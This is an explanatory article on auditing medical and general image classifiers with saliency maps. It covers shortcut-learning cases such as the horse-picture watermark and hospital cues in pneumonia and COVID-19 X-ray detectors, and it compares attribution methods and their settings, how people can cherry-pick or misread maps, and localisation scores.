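# Auditing image classifiers with saliency maps, and how the maps can be manipulated

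## Why auditors look at saliency maps

A saliency map assigns a number to each pixel or region of an image, meant to show how much that part mattered when a program classified the image. Software usually displays the numbers as colours over the original, with warm colours for high values, so the maps are also called heatmaps. Developers, hospitals and regulators use them to check medical software, among other things. For example, even if a program that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays is right nearly every time in testing, its owners may want to know whether it responds to the lungs or to something irrelevant at the edge of the film. A saliency audit is a check that uses saliency maps as evidence about a whole model or a single decision.

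### From an image to a map

The program under audit is a classifier. It receives an image as a grid of numbers, one brightness value per pixel (three for a colour photograph), and returns a number, called the classifier score, for each class it can distinguish, such as "pneumonia" or "horse". A last step often converts the scores into probabilities. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, produces the rule that turns pixels into scores. It runs through thousands of images with known answers and adjusts the model's internal numbers, often millions of them, until the right classes get high scores. Those numbers encode the finished rule, so nobody can simply read it.

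Anyone with the model can measure how the score changes when the image changes. Brightening one pixel slightly, with the others unchanged, may raise the score, lower it or leave it the same. The gradient of the score with respect to that pixel is the change in the score divided by the change in the pixel, for a very small change. If a brightness increase of 0.01 raises the pneumonia score by 0.02, the gradient is 2. If the score does not change, the gradient is 0. A single backward calculation through the network gives the gradients for all pixels.

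Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, turned these gradients into a picture. They took the size of the gradient at each pixel, ignoring its sign, and arranged the results in the shape of the image. They reasoned from a simple classifier whose score is a weighted sum of the pixels, so that a large weight marks an important pixel. Near any one image, a deep network behaves roughly like this classifier, with the gradients as the weights, although it behaves very differently across images in general. The method was fast and didn't need an expert to outline the objects. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still defines a saliency map this way.

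Many other attribution methods (procedures that compute a map from a model and an image) have followed, and they do not all measure the same thing. A gradient map marks the pixels where a slight alteration would change the score most. Other methods divide the score itself among the pixels.

### Shortcuts, and two ways for a map to be good

Auditors look at saliency maps because a model can be right for a bad reason. It may have learned a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but has no proper bearing on it, such as a hospital's marker on an X-ray. Ordinary testing tends to miss shortcuts because the test images usually come from the same collection as the training images, so the cue works on them too. Machine-learning researchers often call reliance on shortcuts the Clever Hans effect. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey,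 describes Hans as a horse that seemed to understand human language but turned out to be responding to slight facial expressions in the person asking, and could not answer when he could not see a face.

Medicine has many similar cases. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by putting a tube into the chest, so many X-rays labeled "collapsed lung" also show a tube, and a classifier can score well by detecting tubes. That classifier would be useless in an emergency department, where the patients who most need the diagnosis have no tube yet.

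Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish between plausible and faithful explanations. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. They were writing about language software, but the distinction also applies to image classifiers. When a model relies on a hospital marker and its heatmap highlights that marker, the map is faithful but implausible, and it is just what an auditor hopes to catch. A heatmap that highlights the tumour when the model used something else is plausible but unfaithful. Durak, Akinci D'Antonoli, Bagci and Aktas (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, a review for radiologists, consider the second case more worrying because nobody can tell such a map from a sound one by inspection.

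Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by looking at it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Comparing it with an expert's answer does not help either, since the expert knows what the model *should* have used. A radiologist who says that a map looks right is judging its plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg also concede that perfect faithfulness is probably unattainable, so the practical question for auditors is whether a map is faithful enough to be useful for a particular model and kind of image.

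### The watermark in the horse pictures

The best-known success of saliency maps comes from outside medicine. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public benchmark of 9,963 photographs in 20 classes. One was a deep neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that statistically summarises edges and textures in small image patches and then applies a weighted sum. On horses, the Fisher vector classifier had an average precision (a measure of how well the scores rank true horse pictures above the rest) of 80.45 out of 100, and the neural network had 81.60. These results gave no reason to distrust either classifier.

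The team computed the maps with layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes the score back through the model until every pixel holds a share of it. The large shares were on the horse and its rider for the neural network, but on a copyright tag in the lower left corner of the picture for the Fisher vector classifier. The researchers then found similar tags on about a fifth of the horse images. Users of the benchmark had overlooked the tags for almost a decade.

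The researchers used two edits to confirm that the Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag. When they removed the tag from a horse picture, the classifier no longer recognised a horse, while the neural network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the Fisher vector classifier's output changed from car to horse.

The map raised the suspicion about the caption, and it is hard to imagine anyone erasing a small caption from a horse picture without some prompt. The edits then proved the suspicion right. That proof depends only on the model's answers, so it would stand even if the map were worthless. Using maps to find suspects and edits to test them has become more important since *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) found that several attribution methods highlight a watermark almost regardless of whether it predicted anything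 in training.

Reading maps one at a time is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also wrote a procedure that sorts the maps of a whole dataset into groups of similar ones. For the Fisher vector classifier, it returned four groups of horse pictures: horse with rider, hurdles and other riding scenery, the tag in upright photographs, and the tag in wide photographs. They also applied it to the neural network, whose horse maps had looked sensible, and found a shortcut for aeroplanes. The network accepted only square images, so the developers had filled out the borders by repeating the edge pixels, and around aeroplanes that filling was mostly plain blue. Changing the filling strongly affected the network's output. Earlier inspection of the maps by eye, across all 20 classes, had not revealed this shortcut.

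### Pneumonia across three hospital systems

The medical study that raised the most alarm about shortcuts relied little on saliency maps. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained neural networks to detect pneumonia on images from the NIH, Mount Sinai or both, then tested them on new images from the same sources and from elsewhere.

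They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one without. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The network trained on both NIH and Mount Sinai images reached 0.931 on new images from those two sources together, and 0.815 on the Indiana images. The Indiana figure is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.745 to 0.885, because Indiana contributed only 39 cases of pneumonia. More surprisingly, the same network did better on the mixture of NIH and Mount Sinai images than on either source alone, scoring 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images and 0.733 on the NIH images.

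The explanation is that pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai X-rays, appearing on 34.2% of them compared with 1.2% of those from the NIH. Mount Sinai therefore supplied 14,515 of the 15,868 pneumonia images in the pool, and a model could predict the label fairly well just by telling the hospitals apart. Zech and colleagues checked this with a trivial rule that ignored the image and ranked each X-ray by its hospital's pneumonia rate, and it scored 0.861.

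The team ran an experiment to test whether the networks actually gained this way, and found that the better the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the more the network relied on it. They assembled five training groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with the same overall rate of pneumonia but a different split between the hospitals. When the two hospitals had equal rates, the network scored 0.739 on the training hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When nearly all the pneumonia was at Mount Sinai (a rate of 9.9%, against 0.1% at the other hospital), the score rose to 0.899 on the training hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

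Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to name the hospital an X-ray came from, which it did correctly for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. The heatmaps in the paper come from this network, not from the pneumonia detector. Some highlight a small metal token that technicians place at the corner of the field to mark the patient's left or right side. These maps show one way a network can recognise a hospital, but they don't show that the pneumonia detector used the token. When the team divided NIH images into 49 squares, about 36 on average were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty, so the token was not the only clue. The heatmaps illustrate the mechanism, but the finding itself came from the Indiana test, the trivial rule and the engineered groups.

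Another network distinguished portable X-rays taken in Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department without a single error. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with light and dark reversed and a different style of text. The researchers noticed this only after going through images by hand.

### COVID-19 detectors and the edges of the film

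In 2020 many groups announced networks that could detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt and audited models of this type in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021). Of the three cases, this audit relied most on saliency maps.

The team assembled its training data in the same way as for the published models. It combined 408 COVID-19 X-rays from an online collection, much of which people had copied from figures in scientific articles, with 112,120 X-rays without COVID-19 from a single American hospital. Every difference between the two sources, including cropping and lettering, therefore matched the diagnosis perfectly. The models did well on new images from this mixture but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia, Spain. Training on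 the Spanish images and testing on the original mixture produced a similar drop. Using simpler models did not help, and neither did counting an X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease on it.

The drop showed that something was wrong but not what, so the team turned to saliency maps. Some of them highlighted the lungs, as one would hope. Many also highlighted the letters that mark left and right, arrows from the journal figures, the corners and edges of the image, the diaphragm, and the shoulders. The Allen School (2021), the authors' department at the University of Washington, quotes Janizek as saying that this could easily have been missed, because such a system may seem to behave well on a handful of X-rays and the problems become clear only over many.

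The researchers then tested each suspicion separately. They swapped the side markers between an X-ray with COVID-19 and one without, and compared the effect with that of swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size. The new marker multiplied the model's odds of COVID-19 by about a million in the image without the disease, and the odds fell by a factor of nearly 300 in the other image. Moving a healthy patient's shoulders up to the top corners of the film, where they tended to appear in the COVID-19 images, multiplied the odds by about 700. These are single examples, but random patches produced comparable effects too rarely to suggest that the results were due to chance.

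For a third line of evidence, which required no saliency maps or image cutting, the team trained a pair of image-generating networks to make X-rays without COVID-19 resemble those with it, and the reverse. The generated images differed from the originals in lung cloudiness, which is a real sign of the disease, and also in their markers and borders. DeGrave told Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* that these images typically fooled the classifiers under audit.

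Saliency maps are useful even when a model is tested in a new hospital, because some shortcuts also work there. DeGrave and colleagues found that the position of the patient differed between positive and negative images in both the American and the Spanish data. A model that used position would keep part of its advantage in the new hospitals, and its score there would overstate its medical skill. The maps drew attention to the shoulders, and the edit confirmed their influence, exposing a fault that a simple comparison of scores would have partly hidden.

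Saliency maps can also miss cues that have no specific location in an image. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, a study of several COVID-19 collections, used detectors built for particular cues rather than saliency maps. In COVIDx, an early public dataset, it found that sharpness and contrast, both properties of the whole image, differed between patients with and without the disease. A model that relied on contrast would use the whole film, including the lungs, so its heatmap could look perfectly reasonable.

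The faulty detectors probably did little harm, though the extent is unclear. DeGrave thought clinical use was "rare or nonexistent", since hospitals had laboratory tests for the virus. But at least one of the models had reached several hospitals, possibly just for research.

### Three uses for the same picture

All of these cases were debugging exercises, meant to find out what is wrong with a model before anyone depends on it. Errors in a saliency map matter least in this setting. The auditor has the model and thousands of images, can test a suspicion by erasing a marker or bringing in X-rays from elsewhere, and loses only an afternoon if the suspicion is wrong. The map therefore only has to be right often enough to be worth following up.

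A radiologist who opens one patient's scan and finds a coloured patch on it is checking a single decision. In their review, Durak and her co-authors suggest asking whether the highlighted region makes medical sense, whether the colour has landed on a label or an artefact, and whether the model's confidence suits the difficulty of the case. These questions are sensible, but they all concern plausibility, and a busy clinician has no means of erasing the patch and running the model again. Durak and her co-authors also warn that when two attribution methods produce different maps for the same scan, a clinician may be tempted to pick the one that agrees with their own reading, which would only confirm what they already believed. In Jacovi and Goldberg's worst case, which also involves a single decision, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing explanation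 that does not reflect how the model arrived at it.

The remaining use is persuasion. A company that sells a classifier can show a hospital's purchasing committee, or a regulator, scans whose saliency maps neatly highlight the disease. Regulators encourage openness about how medical software works, although the law seldom requires a map for each case. Physicians take part in purchasing decisions, and the review advises them to examine a product's explanations as well as its accuracy figures. Few researchers do this themselves. Of 490 radiology studies from 2016 to early 2021 that used end-to-end deep learning, 179 included some form of explanation, but only one formally measured the explanation's quality. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* points out that two vendors can both advertise explainable products, and the buyer has no accepted way to compare them.

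Saliency maps earned their reputation in debugging, where people backed them up with image edits and outside data. Users at a workstation and buyers in a sales meeting usually see the map without that supporting evidence.

### What the argument assumes

The argument is that because the colour is on the diseased area, the model detects the disease and has not taken a shortcut. An auditor needs three premises to draw that conclusion from the picture.

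1. The map shows what the model used.
2. If the model used the right region, it had a sound reason for its decision.
3. Nobody has tampered with the image, the model or the map.

The horse and COVID-19 cases lend the faithfulness premise some support, because the edits bore out what the maps had suggested. But both maps showed a possible problem, which people tend to investigate. A reassuring audit relies on a map that shows no problem, and people seldom follow up on such a map with a test that could prove it wrong. The closest these studies come to confirming a clean map is with the neural network on the horse pictures, whose answers held up when the tag was removed, though the same network relied on the blue borders around aeroplanes.

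The premise about regions can fail even if the map is perfectly faithful, because a map shows where the model responded but not what it responded to there. The tube used to treat a collapsed lung sits in the chest close to that lung, so a coarse patch of colour over that side would satisfy most readers whether the model had detected the collapse or the tube. DeGrave and colleagues were careful about this when their maps highlighted the lungs, writing only that the model *may* take genuine signs of COVID-19 into account.

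Tampering was hardly a concern in the three cases, because the researchers computed the maps themselves and had nothing to sell. A purchasing committee has more reason to worry. Someone may have altered the scan slightly, so that the colour on the map moves while the diagnosis stays the same. Someone may have altered the model so that its maps mislead while its decisions on ordinary images stay the same. Or the map may be just a picture on a slide, which a person can edit. A plausible appearance doesn't rule out any of these, because a manipulator would try to make the map look plausible.

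## Choosing and computing the map

Whether a saliency map shows what the model used depends partly on how the map is computed. Auditors mostly encounter six attribution methods: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM, layer-wise relevance propagation and occlusion. Most of these have settings that visibly change the map. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics, that every method rests on assumptions and that a heatmap has meaning only in relation to those assumptions.

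All six methods start from a classifier score, written $f_c(x)$ for class $c$ and image $x$. The auditor must choose whether to use the raw score or the probability. In a network with two classes, the probability of pneumonia depends on the gap between the pneumonia score and the normal score, so a pixel can raise that probability just by lowering the normal score. Probabilities also level off near 0 and 1, where even a large change in the raw scores may barely change the probability.

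### A model with a known shortcut

Saliency methods are easier to compare on a model whose shortcut is already known. Kirscher planted a shortcut in *When Explanations Lie*, a teaching notebook for the 2026 Educational Challenge of the medical-imaging conference MICCAI. The images are children's chest X-rays from a public collection, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, with 4,708 for training and 624 for testing. Kirscher put a bright square, 8 pixels wide, in the top left corner of every pneumonia image and in the bottom right corner of every normal one, then trained a small neural network on the altered images.

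The network classified all the marked test images correctly, but its accuracy on the same images without markers was only 0.671. About 62% of the test images show pneumonia, so a program that always answered "pneumonia" would have done nearly as well. A network of the same design reached an accuracy of 0.875 after training on unmarked images, so the X-rays contained usable signs of disease.

Kirscher then took one marked pneumonia image and greyed out both corners where a marker could be. The pneumonia probability fell from 1.00 to 0.40, changing the prediction to "normal". This is one image from one training run, and the edit also covered a corner that had no marker, so Kirscher treats the drop in accuracy across the test set as the stronger evidence. Together, the two results leave little doubt that the network relied on the marker, so a useful map of that image should highlight it.

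### Plain gradients and SmoothGrad

In symbols, the gradient map of Simonyan and colleagues, which marks the pixels where a slight change would move the score most, gives pixel $i$ the value

$$S_i=\left|\frac{\partial f_c(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

The calculation has few settings beyond the choice of score and the treatment of signs. In a colour image, each pixel has three gradients, and practitioners usually keep the largest.

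The method has two well-known weaknesses. Gradients vary sharply from one pixel to the next, so the maps look speckled. A gradient can also be tiny for a pixel that matters a great deal. Sarpong and Commey illustrate the second weakness with a model that has one input and the score $1-e^{-5x}$. As the input rises from 0 to 1, the score rises from 0 to 0.993, but most of the rise comes early, and at 1 the gradient is only 0.034. A gradient map would show the input as nearly irrelevant even though it produced the whole score. This problem is called saturation, and it can happen when a network is already so certain that dimming a marker slightly makes no difference.

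SmoothGrad tackles the speckle. The software makes $N$ copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, computes a gradient map for every copy and averages them:

$$S_i=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left|\frac{\partial f_c(x+\epsilon_n)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

Here $\epsilon_n$ is the noise in copy $n$, and $\sigma$ sets its typical size. A high value means the score is sensitive to that pixel across many slightly different versions of the image. The auditor has to choose $N$, $\sigma$ and whether the software drops the signs before or after averaging. If a pixel's gradient is +2 in half of the copies and −2 in the rest, the signed values average to 0, but their sizes average to 2. Sarpong and Commey show that the signed average is exactly the gradient of a softened version of the model, which is why smoothing also defends against manipulated images. The average of sizes is not the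 gradient of any such model.

A cleaner map is not necessarily more faithful to the model. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, made SmoothGrad maps for an ordinary photograph classifier, using up to 800 noisy copies of each image. They compared these with plain gradient maps for a second classifier, trained to resist small pixel changes. As they averaged more copies, the average similarity between the two sets of maps rose by a factor of up to 1.4, so smoothing partly hid a real difference between the models.

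### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients deals with saturation by measuring the gradient at many points instead of one. The auditor first picks a baseline image $x'$ to represent missing information, such as a plain grey square. The software fades from the baseline to the real image in equal steps, computes the gradients at each step and averages them. It then multiplies each pixel's average by the difference between its real brightness and its baseline brightness:

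$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f_c\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The number $\alpha$ runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the real image). In the saturation example, with a baseline of 0, the input's attribution is now 0.993, the whole rise in the score.

More generally, the values of all the pixels add up to the difference between the image's score and the baseline's. At each small step of the fade, the score changes by the sum of each pixel's gradient times its change in brightness. Adding up one pixel's products over all the steps gives that pixel's value, and adding up all the pixels' values gives the total change in score. A positive value therefore means the pixel helped raise the score above the baseline's, and a negative value means it held the score down.

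Auditors can use this property to check the number of steps, which is typically between 20 and 300. If the pixel values don't add up to the score difference, the auditor used too few steps. With 32 steps, the gap for one pneumonia image in Kirscher's unmarked model was 0.07. The sum doesn't show whether the credit is divided sensibly between pixels, though, because a different baseline or a different route from baseline to image would divide it differently.

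The baseline needs the most care of any setting. Any pixel with the same brightness as the baseline gets an attribution of exactly zero, however the model uses it. Air looks dark on an X-ray, so with a black baseline the pocket of air beside a collapsed lung would get almost no attribution. A white baseline would hide a pure white corner marker. Sarpong and Commey consider black almost always wrong for images and prefer an average image or a blurred copy of the original. But a blurred copy gives little attribution to smooth, hazy patches of lung, because blurring barely changes them.

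A report that mentions only a "zero baseline" could mean black or mid-grey, depending on the brightness scale. On the common scale from 0 to 1, 0 is black, but Kirscher's images use a scale from −1 to 1, on which 0 is mid-grey.

### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM looks at a layer inside the network rather than at the pixels. A convolutional network, the usual kind for images, passes the picture through a series of layers. Each layer produces a stack of feature maps, which are small grids recording where some pattern, such as an edge or a texture, occurs in the image. Grad-CAM takes the feature maps of one layer, gives each a weight according to how strongly it affects the class score, adds them up and sets any negative totals to zero:

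$$\alpha_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{u,v}\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial A^k_{uv}},\qquad L_{uv}=\max\Big(0,\ \sum_k\alpha_k A^k_{uv}\Big)$$

$A^k_{uv}$ is the value of feature map $k$ in the cell at position $(u,v)$, and $Z$ is the number of cells. The software then stretches the small grid to the size of the image, which produces the soft blobs seen in medical papers. High values mark regions with patterns associated with a higher score. Regions that lower the score disappear because the method removes negative totals.

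The main setting is which layer to use. Most people use the last convolutional layer, where the patterns are most specific to the class but the grid is coarsest. ResNet-50, a widely used network, reduces a photograph 224 pixels square to a grid of 7 by 7 cells, so each cell corresponds to a square 32 pixels wide. An earlier layer gives a finer grid but simpler patterns.

Many networks finish by averaging each feature map and taking a weighted sum of the averages. For these networks, $\alpha_k$ is the final weight for feature map $k$ divided by $Z$, and the cells of the Grad-CAM map, before negative values are removed, add up to the class score apart from a constant. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) therefore describes the map as a spatial rearrangement of evidence that the score already summarises. An auditor should not count a confident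 score and a strong Grad-CAM map as two separate pieces of evidence.

Grad-CAM also has many variants. Grad-CAM++ changes the weights so that several objects of the same class can all show up, and LayerCAM weights every cell separately instead of averaging over the grid. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a set of recommendations for software that reads tissue slides, advises anyone using Grad-CAM++ to compare it with Grad-CAM on the same model. With vision transformers, a newer type of network that processes an image as a set of patches, researchers must also choose where inside the network to apply the formula. The team behind the chest X-ray study chose one point, and another team might choose a different one.

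### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, is the method that exposed the copyright tag in the horse pictures. It starts with the class score at the output and passes it back one layer at a time. Each unit in the network divides the amount it holds among the units that fed into it, in proportion to what they contributed:

$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'}z_{i'j}}R_j,\qquad z_{ij}=x_iw_{ij}$$

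$R_j$ is the amount that unit $j$ holds, $x_i$ is the output of unit $i$, and $w_{ij}$ is the strength of the connection between them. If a unit holds 6 and received contributions of 2 and 1, it passes back 4 and 2. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixel values add up to the score. Positive values are evidence for the class and negative values are evidence against it.

The basic rule produces very large shares when contributions nearly cancel. If a unit holds 1 and received contributions of 3 and −2.9, the denominator is 0.1, and the rule passes back 30 and −29. A common remedy, the epsilon rule, adds a small constant to the denominator. With a constant of 0.1, the shares shrink to 15 and −14.5, but they add up to only 0.5, so half of the original 1 is lost. Another remedy, the gamma rule, gives extra weight to positive contributions.

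People often apply different LRP rules in different layers, so the name alone doesn't identify the calculation. An auditor needs the rule and the constant for every layer, because these choices can matter a lot. Sarpong and Commey point out that in one simple kind of network, using the epsilon rule in every layer gives the same map as multiplying each pixel's gradient by its brightness. LRP is then closely related to the plain gradient and has the same weakness on saturated inputs.

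### Occlusion

Occlusion needs no access to the inside of the model. The software covers a region $R$ of the image with a patch, runs the classifier again and records how far the score drops:

$$S_R=f_c(x)-f_c(x_{\setminus R})$$

The method then moves the patch and repeats the measurement until it has covered the whole image. Kirscher used a patch 8 pixels wide and moved it 4 pixels at a time, which takes 225 runs for one small X-ray. The map is easy to read because each value is the measured result of an edit, much like removing the tag from the horse pictures.

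The result still depends on the patch size. Bansal and colleagues placed a tennis ball on a black background 224 pixels wide and tried patches from 5 to 53 pixels wide. When the ball was 84 pixels wide, patches of 5, 17 and 29 pixels gave a blank map because none of them hid enough of the ball to affect the score. When the ball was 19 pixels wide, the larger patches highlighted an area bigger than the ball. On real photographs, changing the patch width by a single pixel barely changed how the maps looked, but their measured accuracy at locating objects varied by about 10%.

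The auditor must also choose what to put in the patch. An X-ray with a grey square on it is an off-data input, meaning an image unlike any the model receives in use, so the score may drop because of the square rather than the loss of what was under it. Covering one region at a time can also make important regions look unimportant. If a network can recognise a hospital from either the side marker or the border of the film, hiding either one alone may not change the score.

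Software packages use different sign conventions. In Kirscher's notebook, high values mark important regions. The occlusion tool in MONAI, a software library for medical imaging, returns the probability that remains after covering each region, so low values mark the important ones. Colouring MONAI's output by the notebook's convention highlights the least important regions.

### Five maps of one corner marker

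Kirscher applied five of the six methods, all except LRP, to the marked pneumonia image. The notebook then computes the share of each map inside the marker, which is the sum of the values there divided by the sum over the whole image. The marker fills 64 of the 4,096 pixels, or 1.6%, so a uniform map would have a share of about 0.016.

| Method | Main settings | Share of the map inside the marker |
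|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Absolute values | 0.26 |
| SmoothGrad | 20 copies, noise of 0.08 on a scale from −1 to 1 | 0.27 |
| Integrated Gradients | Grey baseline, 32 steps | 0.57 |
| Grad-CAM | One convolutional layer | 0.02 |
| Occlusion | Grey patch 8 pixels wide, moved 4 pixels at a time | 1.00 |

Grad-CAM put barely more of its total on the marker than an even spread would. Kirscher attributes this to Grad-CAM's coarse grid, which can blur away a small object in a corner, and warns against concluding that the model ignored the marker. An auditor who had only the Grad-CAM map could easily have approved a model that gets a third of unmarked images wrong. The gradient and SmoothGrad maps put most of their total outside the marker, but the marker's share was still about 17 times what an even spread would give.

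The perfect result for occlusion was partly luck. The patch was exactly as large as the marker, and its first position covered the marker completely. Covering only half of the marker apparently made almost no difference, since otherwise some of the map would have spilled over the marker's edge. The network's confidence was so high that half a marker was probably enough to keep the probability near 1. A patch 4 pixels wide might therefore not have revealed the marker at all. Auditors of real products don't know the size of a shortcut in advance, so they need to try several patch sizes.

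These figures come from one image, and the methods could rank differently with another shortcut. Grad-CAM would do much better with a cue that covered half of the film.

### From numbers to colours

A computed map is a grid of numbers, and displaying it as a picture involves more choices, such as whether to keep the numbers' signs. Without the signs, a pixel that lowers the pneumonia score looks the same as one that raises it. That may be fine for finding a marker, since influence in either direction is suspicious, but it is a poor way to show a doctor the evidence for a diagnosis.

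Scaling is easier to overlook. Software usually stretches the colours of each map separately, so that its largest value gets the strongest colour. A map with a peak of 0.001 then looks as intense as one with a peak of 10, even if the first is mostly numerical noise. Equally red patches on two patients' scans therefore need not mean equally strong evidence. Kirscher scales each displayed map separately to make it visible, but recommends a shared scale or the unscaled numbers for any comparison.

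Display software may also hide values below a cut-off, clip the highest ones or blend neighbouring cells. With a high enough cut-off, a map that covers half of the chest shrinks to a neat spot. Under the pathology recommendations, researchers should report any such processing along with the method.

### How far the methods agree

The largest of these comparisons on medical images is *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* (Sigut, Fumero and colleagues, 2023), which used eye photographs. The researchers trained 20 networks, five of each of four designs, to detect glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. They computed maps for 148 test photographs with nine methods, and dropped two after a test with scrambled training labels.

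To compare the rest, the team kept only the pixels in each map with at least 75% of its highest value. They calculated the share of these pixels in each of six sectors of the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and in the background. They then measured agreement between methods by rank correlation, which is 1 when two methods put all the values in the same order and around 0 when the orders are unrelated.

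The plain gradient and SmoothGrad agreed closely, with a median correlation of 0.943 over the 20 networks. The plain gradient and Integrated Gradients had a median of only 0.401, and individual networks ranged from 0.250 to 0.606. Grad-CAM and occlusion agreed so poorly with the other methods, and with each other, that they were left out of the study's list of notable pairs, which goes down to 0.353. Some pairs of methods applied to the same trained network agreed little better than the maps of a trained network and an untrained one with random weights, which correlated at 0.25 at most.

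These figures are rough because they count agreement by sector, so two maps can highlight different pixels in the same sector and still count as agreeing. The 75% cut-off also excludes all but the most strongly highlighted areas.

*Explainable Deep Learning for Malaria Parasite Detection and Species Differentiation* (2026) compared Grad-CAM with LIME and SHAP in a small pilot on blood smears and found moderate agreement. LIME hides random combinations of image regions and fits a simple weighted sum to the model's outputs. SHAP divides the model's score among parts of the image according to each part's average effect in many combinations. The areas highlighted by a pair of methods overlapped by 0.58 on average, measured as the shared area divided by the combined area. In one detection the overlap was only 0.29. Grad-CAM highlighted a staining artefact at the edge of the picture, LIME highlighted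 the body of the parasite, and SHAP highlighted no particular area. The researchers would send such a case to a human reviewer, which seems sensible, though the disagreement doesn't show which map to trust.

Saliency methods can disagree without any of them being faulty. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change to one pixel, while occlusion removes a whole region, and a model can respond strongly to one and hardly at all to the other. Sarpong and Commey suggest ruling out ordinary explanations first. Both maps should use the same score and the same units, whether pixels or regions. The auditor should compare the baselines and rerun each method with more steps or samples to see whether its map stabilizes. The auditor should report a difference as real only if it remains after these checks.

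Agreement between maps needs the same caution. SmoothGrad averages gradients, so its match with the plain gradient in the glaucoma study was almost guaranteed, and a vendor who shows both maps adds very little evidence. Two methods that work differently, such as Integrated Gradients and occlusion, make a better pair. If either highlights something with no medical meaning, the auditor can test it by editing the image, as Kirscher did with the marker.

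### Fixing the settings before anyone looks

Running several methods gives an auditor more chances to find a shortcut, but it also gives a seller more maps to choose from. Five methods with four settings each produce 20 maps of the same decision, and one of them may well highlight the tumour by chance. Some methods offer even more choice. Bansal and colleagues found that LIME's map of a photograph can change when only the random seed (the number that starts the computer's random draws) changes. They also found that averages over a whole dataset can hide this instability, so a method's good average score doesn't show that the one map on a slide is reliable.

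Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, show how selective reporting could work. They trained three network designs to sort chest X-rays into five classes, and all three had an AUC above 0.99. They then compared each network's maps from an early and a late stage of training, using 2,430 images that every network classified correctly at both stages. With LayerCAM, InceptionV3 looked the most stable, with an overlap of 0.777 between its early and late maps, against 0.699 for DenseNet201. With Grad-CAM++, InceptionV3's overlap was 0.643, lower than DenseNet201's 0.690. A company selling InceptionV3 could publish only the LayerCAM figure.

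The experiment covers only three networks and two closely related methods. A stable map is also not necessarily faithful, because the later training changed the networks, and a faithful map might have had to change with them. But the reversal supports the authors' main point that a stability figure applies to a model and method together. They want regulators to require companies to name the attribution method in their applications and to repeat the validation if they change it.

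The remedy is to write down the methods and settings before anyone sees a map of the audited images. The auditor can tune settings that need trial and error, such as the noise in SmoothGrad, on separate images and then leave them unchanged. Sarpong and Commey offer a ten-item checklist that includes the score, the baseline, the number of steps or samples, the random seeds and the treatment of signs and colours. Their worked example for Integrated Gradients on a photograph classifier fits in one paragraph. The audit file should also include every map the plan called for, even those that look wrong.

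## Checking the map against the diseased region

An auditor can compare saliency maps with outlines that radiologists have drawn around the disease. Localisation is how well the highlighted area matches the outline. The comparison is popular because several public X-ray collections include outlines and the result is a number, but that number mostly measures plausibility.

### Three scores for one small map

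The invented map below has 16 cells. The four in bold lie inside the radiologist's outline.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 0 | **4** | **4** | 5 |
| Row 3 | 0 | **3** | **1** | 3 |
| Row 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The simplest score uses only the map's highest value. Here that is the 5, which lies just outside the outline, so the map counts as a miss. The hit rate of a set of maps is the proportion whose highest value falls inside the outline. Some researchers call this test the pointing game.

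Intersection over union, or IoU, compares areas, so it needs a cut-off to decide which cells count as highlighted. With a cut-off at half of the highest value, five cells count, and three of them are inside the outline. The highlighted area $M$ and the outline $G$ together cover six cells:

$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{|M\cap G|}{|M\cup G|}=\frac{3}{6}=0.5$$

An IoU of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means no overlap. Researchers usually report the average over many images.

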